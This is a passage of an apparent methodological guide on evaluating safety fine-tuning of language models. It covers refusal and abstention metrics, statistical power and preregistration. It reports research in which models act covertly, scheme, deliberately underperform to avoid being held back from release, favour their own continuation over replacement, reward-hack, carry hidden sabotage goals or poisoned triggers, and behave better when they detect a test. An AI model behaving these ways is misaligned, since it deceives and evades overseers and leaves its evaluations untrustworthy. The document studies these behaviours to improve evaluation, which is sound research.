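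For random abstention in the example, the figure is 1.25. If wrong answers are more harmful than that, even random abstention reduces the total damage, but the model would do even better by answering nothing. A developer who defends this kind of change is in effect arguing that people shouldn't use the model for these questions.

An increase in abstention counts as an improvement if the fine-tuned model mostly declines questions the starting model got wrong, and the break-even penalty is smaller than the harm an error would actually do in the intended use. Such an increase supports the claim that the model makes fewer false statements, but doesn't by itself show that the model knows more or judges its own knowledge better.

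When a question is about something that doesn't exist, abstaining or pointing out the mistake is always correct. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others, worded the same way, about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the real ones, perhaps because traces of those appeared in their training data. A fabrication test that uses only invented items can therefore miss the questions on which models fabricate most. Including matching questions about real items also helps identify a model that declines everything.

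### Refusal, harm and lost ability

Refusing a harmful request corresponds to abstaining, but a model can also reply safely without refusing. In the fine-tuning study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful answers, so some answers complied with a request without being harmful.

Refusal rate and the rate of harmful content can each mislead if used alone. If a developer trains a model to replace flat refusals with safe, informative answers, the model refuses less often and appears less safe by refusal rate. If the developer measures only harmful content, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

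Testing a model on harmless requests can show whether it refuses indiscriminately. XSTest, a test set from 2024, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Because the set is public, developers may have trained on its prompts, so a study should also include newly written pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

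Suppose a starting model complies with 40 of the 200 unsafe requests (20%) and refuses 25 of the 250 safe ones (10%). After fine-tuning, it complies with 10 unsafe requests (5%) and refuses 100 safe ones (40%). If the model had achieved the same fall in compliance by refusing at random, it would have refused three-quarters of the requests it used to answer, including about 169 more safe ones. The fine-tuned model refuses only 75 more safe requests, so it is more selective than random refusal.

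However, a system prompt alone might get the same trade-off, or a better one, from the starting model. The tester can give that model increasingly strict system prompts and record both rates for each. If one prompt lowers compliance to 5% while the model refuses only 30% of the safe requests, the training has done worse than the prompt.

GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March, and it also answered far fewer opinion-poll questions. Testing it on plainly harmless requests would have shown how far the drop in answers extended.

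A safety method can also reduce harm by making the model less capable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics with and without SafeLoRA, the method for preserving earlier safety training, and their tests show how much capability a model can lose.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
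| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, version with the fewest harmful answers | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The version with the fewest harmful answers lost most of what the model had gained in mathematics. The most accurate version kept nearly all of that gain and gave harmful answers only 0.7 points more often. A developer who reported only the lowest harm rate would hide the lost accuracy and might choose the wrong version. The tradeoff also varied across models and datasets. SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety in a small Qwen model with the same mathematics data, but worsened both in a larger one with science questions.

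Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, so their results don't show whether SafeLoRA made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Choosing an outcome and its guards

A study needs one *primary outcome* that matches its claim and at least one *guard measure* that would get worse if the primary outcome improved in an unwanted way.

| Claim | Primary outcome | Guard measures |
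|---|---|---|
| The model gives fewer false answers | Wrong answers per question | Right answers per question; starting model's accuracy on newly declined questions |
| The model is better at judging what it knows | Wrong answers per attempt, with both models at the same coverage | Accuracy when both models must answer everything |
| The model invents less in long answers | Unsupported claims as a share of those checked | Supported claims per answer; share of requests declined |
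| The model stops describing made-up things as real | Share of made-up items it treats as real | Abstention on obscure real items with the same wording |
| The model gives less harmful help | Share of harmful requests that get harmful content | Refusals of similar harmless requests; coherence; scores on ordinary tasks |
| The model refuses harmful requests more reliably | Share of harmful requests refused | Refusals of similar harmless requests; harmfulness of the answers it still gives |

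Wrong answers per question is the best primary outcome for the first claim because it measures how often users get a false answer when they ask a question. It also falls when a model declines questions at random, so developers have to report the number of right answers with it. If both fall, they should also report the break-even penalty so that readers can compare it with how harmful errors are in their own work. For the second claim, comparing models at equal coverage prevents one from looking more perceptive just because it attempts only easy questions.

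The developer should decide before testing how much loss on each guard is acceptable, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. A loss that isn't statistically significant could still be too large. Suppose refusals of 250 harmless requests rise from 10% to 12%. The 95% margin of error on that rise is about 5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, so the true rise could be 7 points, and the developer can't claim it was less than 5. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin, but ruling out a small loss often takes more harmless requests than harmful ones.

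## Does the improvement hold outside the test?

Even with good comparison models, a matched harness and an accurate judge, a developer may measure an improvement that exists only in tests. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes, or acts as if it recognizes, that it is being tested. Safety training can increase evaluation awareness by accident, because training tasks often look like tests, with invented companies, convenient temptations and an automatic grader. A model that behaves well only when these signs are present earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Unlike the practice effect called testing, this problem can occur without any leaked prompts.

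Let *q* be the share of test runs that the model takes for a test, *f*ₜ its failure rate in those runs and *f*ᵣ its failure rate in the rest. Then

measured failure rate = *q* × *f*ₜ + (1 − *q*) × *f*ᵣ

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model recognizes 10% of test runs as tests. It fails in 2% of the runs it recognizes and 20% of the rest, so its measured failure rate is 18.2%. If fine-tuning only raises the share it recognizes to 80%, the measured rate falls to 5.6%, but users whose requests never look like tests still get failures 20% of the time. If fine-tuning instead leaves recognition at 10% and cuts the failure rate in unrecognized runs from 20% to 6%, the measured rate is also 5.6%. Testing with more prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which of these changes had occurred.

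### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, studied this problem in the case of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe the joint study. As a stand-in for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

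Researchers taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and apply a set of written rules before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. The training tasks covered only one kind of covert behavior, secretly breaking rules. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which included tests for sabotage, cheating and deliberately poor performance. Different people had built these environments independently of the training tasks.

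| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but both models also mentioned testing more often. To find out whether this affected behavior, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted such remarks. Both organizations therefore accept that awareness of being tested may explain part of the fall.

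The table limits how much of the improvement *stated* awareness can explain. Even if every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, those runs would account for only 4.5 points of its 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. So if both rates in the table describe the same runs, most of o3's improvement came in runs where it didn't mention a test. This calculation doesn't limit how much unstated awareness could explain.

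The improvement was smaller on a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI has a set of conversations, representative of real ones, in which a model might falsely claim to have finished a task. Training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% on the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that it measures the two differently and does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the model recognized the scheming tests as tests. Another is that rules about secrecy and strategic deception carry over only partly to everyday false claims about finished work.

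### A comparison run without safety training

The researchers also compared an early and a late version of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that targeted only capability and included no safety training. Stated awareness on the alignment tests rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

This run is a rough placebo. It shows that training can raise awareness without any safety content, so a developer who sees a rise after safety fine-tuning can't assume that the safety examples caused it. But the run used different tasks and probably far more computation than the anti-scheming training, so it can't show how much awareness an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning would have added.

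Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make models somewhat more aware that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of answers with any sign of this awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

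The capability run also shows that awareness does not guarantee good behavior. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up on the same run, reports that the model increasingly reasoned about graders and monitoring, yet its misbehavior stayed high or increased in many of the alignment tests. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Its rate of misbehavior on this test rose and fell during training, with no significant net change.

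A model that detects a test has a reason to behave well only if it expects good behavior to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed that expectation by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. The study used training instead of a prompt because a model might recognize a prompt about graders as a test.

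Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With the late version from the capability run, the copy that expected a reward for finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that expected a reward for honesty broke it 9% of the time. With an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Because the two copies had matched training, the difference between their rates reflects the content of the documents.

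An honesty score from the late version would therefore depend heavily on what the model believed the grader wanted. Safety fine-tuning could improve such a score by changing that belief. These versions of o3 had not yet received safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that the released model behaves this way.

### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

The easiest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to count its remarks about tests. A high count can be enough to make a test unusable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked about being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

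A low rate of reasoning about graders is harder to interpret. In an OpenAI test that pressures a model to falsify a log, falsification fell from 95.2% in the late capability version of o3 to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to mention the grader. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

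Researchers can also look for awareness of testing in a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues compared six open models' activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. The difference gave a direction in each model's internal space that helped to separate real conversations from test questions. But this direction barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and was mostly no better than a random direction's.

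This means that a developer can't use either measure as a substitute for the other. It doesn't prove that the models were silently aware, because the direction may partly reflect differences in subject and style between real conversations and test questions.

### Turning awareness up and down

A stronger check is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its score changes. In *activation steering*, researchers add or subtract a direction like the one above while the model writes. When Anthropic subtracted such a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured misalignment rose from zero to roughly 8%.

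Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model saw the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The score was the share of cases in which the model argued for keeping the current system when it was that system, and for switching when it was the replacement.

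A Nemotron model with 49 billion weights scored 56.7% normally, 56.2% when the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and 39.9% when they induced that awareness. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that awareness was not masking a stronger bias. That is reasonable for the unchanged model, which used phrases about testing in only 0.8% of its outputs and may have had little awareness to suppress. The drop under induced awareness is more worrying for a fine-tuning study, because unrelated training that made this model more aware could improve its score by up to about 17 points without changing how it treats replacement when it is unaware of being tested.

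The suppression may also have been too weak, since it reduced phrases about testing only from 0.8% to 0.7%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering at a single layer hardly changed behavior in three models, even though the internal signal was strong. An unchanged score is good evidence only if a separate check shows that the steering changed the model's awareness.

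Steering can also have side effects. A Qwen model's score in the replacement test fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when steering suppressed awareness and to 27.0% when steering induced it. Awareness can't easily explain why the score fell in both cases, but chance can, because the score's standard deviation between ordinary runs was about 15 points. Steering may also have disrupted the model more generally. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made one model return empty answers, which a safety test might count as harmless. Steering along a random direction at the same strength serves as a control for such effects.

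A sentence in the prompt may work better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to reveal unspoken awareness of evaluation through a marker in its output. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, a larger effect than steering had. Telling it that it was deployed did much less, perhaps because companies can also test deployed models. Both sentences might fail on models without such a marker, so a tester still needs to check that the prompt worked.

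### Misbehavior as a performance

Awareness of being tested can make models look safer than they are, but Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that it can also make them look less safe. They think a model may misbehave in a test to please safety researchers, who would find misbehavior interesting.

Baek and colleagues asked models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. Even when the system prompt said they were deployed, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time, and text written in a researcher's style raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues reason that if models hid their misbehavior whenever they suspected a test, they should also have hidden it in experiments that merely told them they were deployed, but models do misbehave in those experiments. They also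 found that training models to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, made the models more sensitive to signs of evaluation.

This evidence is indirect. Asking a model whether it is in a test may create the suspicion it reports, and Baek and colleagues concede that a scheming model might not trust the signs it detects. Their experiments with internal activity could not determine whether sycophancy or scheming was the better explanation.

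If a model sometimes misbehaves because it detects a test, it will fail more often in the tests it recognizes than in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 30% of the runs it classifies as tests and 5% of the others. Fine-tuning that stopped only the test-specific misbehavior would greatly improve the model's score without changing anything for users. Fine-tuning that helped users could appear to fail if it also made the model recognize more tests.

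Awareness and misbehavior can rise together. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model learns that a high score will prevent its release, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the late capability version of o3 and the released model, reasoning about graders or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI suspects that the released model was partly trying to avoid being held back from release, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the model was putting on a performance. But a developer who sees frequent awareness can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

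### Making tests look like real use

Testers can also try to keep models from noticing that they are being tested by making tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* examines whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. The researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had another model play the user and simulate the tools' replies.

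To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed models pairs of transcripts, one from staff members' real use of Claude Code and one from the simulation with similar tasks. The most accurate model identified the simulation 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when the simulation contained the sabotage scenarios, every model they checked this way distinguished it from real use more than half the time. The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject.

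Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as fake-looking tool replies, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable when testing dangerous situations that models rarely meet in real use. Awareness from the task is less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would then become suspicious there too.

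The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. The models also differed in how often they mentioned testing. With reasoning turned on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. These rates can be compared fairly only if the tester can see the same kind of text from every model.

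The simulation software can also distort the comparison, because it can go back and try a different approach when a model refuses or becomes suspicious. A report on only the final version of each conversation would therefore leave out many moments when the model was suspicious. Souly and colleagues report rates for the final version, for any version, and averaged over versions. If the treated model is suspicious more often, the software will also restart its conversations more often, so the two models will face different tests.

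Another approach starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether the resulting conversations were real or tests.

| Source of conversation | Classified as a test | Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
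|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

The cheating tests are another reason not to rely on stated awareness. GPT-5.2 identified all of them when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

The method also predicted changes in real use fairly well. The researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests of difficult past conversations in 13 cases where a misbehavior's rate later changed by at least half. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. Its largest error was on the model's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the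 actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the real product.

In a fine-tuning study, the developer can have the starting and treated models reply to the same saved conversations. Outside researchers don't have a company's production data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. In the same study, using replies to WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 64% of the time, averaged over types of misbehavior. Chance would give 50%.

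Neither source contains many dangerous situations, so developers still need tests built for those, and real incidents are a good starting point. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after problems with it, then built tests from the failures. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in production. Tests made from past failures need a freshly measured baseline because of regression to the mean.

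### Transfer to untrained situations

An improvement can also fail to carry over because the training covered only one kind of situation and the model behaves differently in others. In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that had learned to cheat on tasks for reward became misaligned more broadly. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some *agentic* tests, in which a model carries out tasks with tools.

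The agentic tasks were tests too, so evaluation awareness is not the most natural explanation. It is still possible, because some of those tasks imitated real programming work and may have been harder to recognize as tests. Either way, a developer who ran only chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked completely.

The situation that brings back the misbehavior can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, and its accuracy on a test of truthfulness didn't fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. These answers were not limited to recipes or poison.

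Someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to test fishing trips. A developer can search its own training data for such cues, but an outside tester usually can't. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making the standard tests as broad as possible, but doubt that this reliably catches unknown triggers.

The anti-scheming training carried over better than this, reducing covert actions in many situations unlike the training tasks. The researchers also tried it on a version of o4-mini that they had given a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The training largely suppressed the goal, but further adversarial testing still found cases in which the model pursued it. In another experiment, more capability training after the anti-scheming training raised o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. Højmark and colleagues add that the training's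 benefits carried over significantly less well to new situations if the model had been more aware of its graders while learning, so awareness can weaken the training as well as distort the later test.

### What a claim needs

Showing that the model behaves better in new situations requires tests that differ from the training data in more than wording. If the training used chats, at least one test should involve tools and several steps. Another test should contain cues from any training data that taught or displayed the bad behavior. Evaluators should also run all of these tests on the placebo fine-tune.

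To support a claim about ordinary users, the developer needs to compare both models' replies in conversations from real use. For rare, high-stakes behavior, the developer should make the test environment as realistic as possible and check whether the models can tell it from real use. If they can, the developer should limit the claim to behavior in that test and not extend it to real emergencies.

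A claim that the improvement holds outside the test also requires checking whether each model in the comparison recognizes that it is being tested. The developer should report how often each model says it may be in a test and how well it can identify a test when asked. If those rates differ between models, or are high for all of them, the developer should then raise and lower each model's awareness of being tested and measure how its failure rate changes. The table gives invented failure rates for such an experiment.

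| | Test as written | Awareness suppressed | Awareness induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| Treated model | 5% | 18% | 3% |
| Improvement (points) | 15 | 4 | 5 |

On the test as written, fine-tuning seems to lower the failure rate by 15 points. When awareness is suppressed in both models, the improvement is only 4 points, which is the better estimate for users who don't seem like testers. Most of the other 11 points came from the treated model recognizing the test more often. If the improvement had stayed near 15 points in all three columns, awareness would be an unlikely explanation, provided that suppression worked about equally well on both models and steering in a random direction left their failure rates unchanged.

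## What should be fixed before the results are seen?

A developer who follows the advice so far will collect many results, from several arms, outcomes, judges and test conditions, and often from several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Some will show an improvement by luck. If the developer chooses which to report after seeing them all, readers can't tell the lucky results from the real ones. *Preregistration* is meant to prevent this by having the researcher write down the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, with a date that others can check.

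### How choosing afterward creates false findings

Suppose that fine-tuning changed nothing. A test at the usual 5% level still finds a difference one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Only half of all false positives point toward improvement, so the chance of at least one false *improvement* is about 40%. Tests that reuse the same answers are not independent, which lowers both figures but usually leaves them well above 5%. The same problem arises when a developer runs only one test but would have run another if the data had looked different, because the choice of test still depends on the results.

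The wording of a judge's instructions can greatly change how harmful a model appears. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, all with the same definition of harm, and had it score the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and its gap to GLM-5 ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 points. GLM-5 looked 7.2 points more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one version and 1.8 points less harmful with another. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was the most accurate. But a developer who tried all 12 and kept the most flattering could triple the apparent difference between two models using the same answers.

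Researchers face similar choices with prompts and subgroups. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with the prompt they started from. They scored each prompt on the group of comments it handled worst, such as those mentioning a particular religion. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, but even if none of the 36 were really better, chance alone would give the best one an average gain of 2.7 points. The choice of groups can also hide an effect. When they split the examples of another dataset into ten random groups, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to zero, although the models' answers were the same.

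Choosing the best of several training runs can make a useless recipe look effective. If five runs of such a recipe have failure rates with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best run's rate will be about 3.5 points below average. This advantage can be real, and users will benefit if the developer releases that run. But it comes from picking the best of five runs, so it disappears when the comparison also uses the best of five placebo runs.

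In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that models show strong human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models from different companies that agreed, which would look like a check on the result. Vaccaro argues that AI experiments are especially exposed to this problem because trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist has to recruit more people.

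### What the plan fixes

A plan for a fine-tuning study should fix the estimand, the primary outcome, the guard measures, the smallest effect that matters, the arms, the exclusions, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the analysis, and the procedure for amending any of these.

Researchers should choose the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, first because the other decisions depend on it. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second, because estimates of the second must account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Researchers studying fine-tuning must also choose between estimating the effect in one particular trained model and the average effect of the training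 recipe.

The smallest effect that matters is the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as whether to release the model. It determines how much data the study needs and makes a null result interpretable. An interval from −1 to +1 point rules out a useful improvement, while one from −10 to +10 rules out almost nothing.

Rules for excluding responses should be fixed in advance because they can reverse a result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had hit the length limit, and for none of the patients' questions. Counting the empty replies as complete failures makes GPT-5.2 seem to withhold more from doctors, but excluding them shows that it withheld more from patients, as the other five models did. Both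 rules are defensible, but Gringras had registered the exclusion in advance, so the result could not have influenced the choice.

The checkpoint rule can simply be to use the last checkpoint from every run. A developer who wants the best checkpoint should choose it on separate development prompts, and choose the placebo's the same way. The plan should also specify the judge's exact version and instructions. Researchers who follow Vaccaro's template disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have picked it because it gave the expected answer.

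### What counts as one observation

The *unit of analysis* is whatever a study treats as one independent observation. For a claim about a training recipe, the unit is the training run, so thousands of answers from one run count as one observation of the recipe.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned their models five times in each setting, changing only the random seed, and tested every resulting model on the same 440 unsafe requests. In the most variable setting, a small Llama model after four passes through the data, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This variation did not undermine their main finding, because fine-tuning made the model substantially less safe in every setting, but it would have been too large to support a comparison of two safety methods a few points apart.

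A range of 9 points among five results suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Chance in testing on 440 requests could account for a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, which leaves a little over 3 for the training. Fraser and colleagues singled out this setting as the most extreme, so a typical one probably varies less. Failure rates near zero also usually vary less. A standard deviation of 3 points is therefore a cautious assumption.

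Variation between runs also depends on the outcome being measured, so a developer can't assume that one outcome is stable because another was. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model scored 76.2 and 68.7, and scores varied more between seeds than with any change in data or recipe that the study tested. Yet the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed across three seeds.

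If each of *R* training runs in an arm gives *K* answers to each of *N* prompts, the variance of the arm's average failure rate is roughly

*V*(prompts)/*N* + *V*(runs)/*R* + *V*(answers)/(*N* × *R* × *K*)

The three *V*s are the variances between prompts, between training runs and between repeated answers. (The formula leaves out the variance that arises because particular runs tend to fail on particular prompts. Its contribution also shrinks as *N* and *R* grow.) Adding prompts reduces the first and third terms but not the second.

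Suppose that training lowers the failure rate from 12% to 8%, and the developer wants 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If there were no variation between runs, the number of independent prompts needed in each arm would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Now suppose that runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and that each arm has five. The margin of error from training alone is then

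2.31 × 3 × √(2/5) ≈ 4.4 points

The multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from only ten runs. The margin is larger than the 4-point effect, and it stays at 4.4 even with a million prompts.

| Training runs per arm | 95% margin if runs vary by 1 point | 95% margin if runs vary by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±4.3 | ±12.9 |
| 3 | ±2.3 | ±6.8 |
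| 5 | ±1.5 | ±4.4 |
| 10 | ±0.9 | ±2.8 |
| 20 | ±0.6 | ±1.9 |

With a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes about ten runs per arm to have 80% power for a 4-point effect.

If a developer treated five runs of 880 prompts as 4,400 independent answers per arm, the margin would shrink to a misleadingly small 1.3 points or so. Even if the safety data had no effect, the developer would find a significant difference about half the time.

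The same mistake can occur with any larger unit. IatroBench contains 3,600 answers, but only five models could be used to test one of its registered hypotheses, that models with more safety training withhold more from patients. Gringras reports that this test was underpowered.

### Paired and clustered prompts

Giving both models the same prompts makes a study more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. If the treated model passes and the placebo fails on 6% of prompts, and the reverse happens on 2%, the failure rate again falls by 4 points, but detecting the fall takes about 385 shared prompts instead of 880 per arm.

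Averaging several answers to each prompt also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. For refusal tests, Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt.

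Neither method reduces the variation between runs. In another of Wang's examples, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints turned a borderline difference between two training methods into a very significant one. This is good evidence that one run was better than the other, but weaker evidence that one training method is better, because neighboring checkpoints of one run are not separate runs.

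Prompts are often less independent than they look. If a developer writes ten wordings of each scenario, a model that fails on one will tend to fail on the others. With *m* prompts per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective number is

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If 880 prompts come in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the effective sample size is about 238. Claims within an answer and turns within a conversation also form clusters. The analysis can account for clustering by resampling whole clusters or by using a mixed model, as NIST recommends, to estimate the variation between questions separately from the variation within them.

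### Several outcomes, and abilities that must not decline

When a study has several outcomes, the developer can name one as primary and correct the others for the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the *p*-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest. With three secondary outcomes, it compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. If the values are 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first counts as significant. The second exceeds 0.025, so the third doesn't count either, although it is below 0.05.

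Guard measures need a *non-inferiority test*, which passes only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the largest loss the plan allows. If the developer can claim success only when every guard passes, the guards need no correction for multiple testing, because adding guards makes a false claim of success less likely.

These tests need many questions and may need many training runs. If both models truly score 70% on an ability test, ruling out a 3-point loss with 80% power takes about 3,660 questions per model when each model gets different questions. If both models answer the same questions and their results differ on 10% of them, it takes about 870. If ability varies by 3 points between training runs, five runs per arm can't rule out a 3-point loss, even when the observed loss is zero.

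*Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), a study of training models on Nepali, preregistered the labels "better", "non-inferior" and "no detectable difference" for its comparisons. Separating the last two prevents researchers from presenting a small study's lack of data as proof that nothing was lost.

### Preregistration in practice

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments on whether AI coding agents copy cheating from their teammates. In one of them, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems,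 which are a small sample of programming tasks. Vaid compared conditions within each problem, so differences in difficulty could not be mistaken for an effect.

The experiments also show why a plan needs room for corrections. In the first one, only 78% of the submissions that Vaid's program flagged as cheating were actually cheating. After a revision, the figure was above 99% in the next six. Vaid dated and explained the changes made during an experiment, and treated the pooled analysis of all the experiments as secondary because it was planned later. The protocols will become public only when the paper is published, so outsiders cannot yet check the timing.

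*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is closer to a study of safety fine-tuning. It compares fabricated citations in twelve models from successive training stages. Naboulsi froze 900 questions before testing and published their hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. When 45 legal questions later turned out to be too recent, Naboulsi followed a rule in the plan, replacing them with a random draw from the same pool and keeping the original file.

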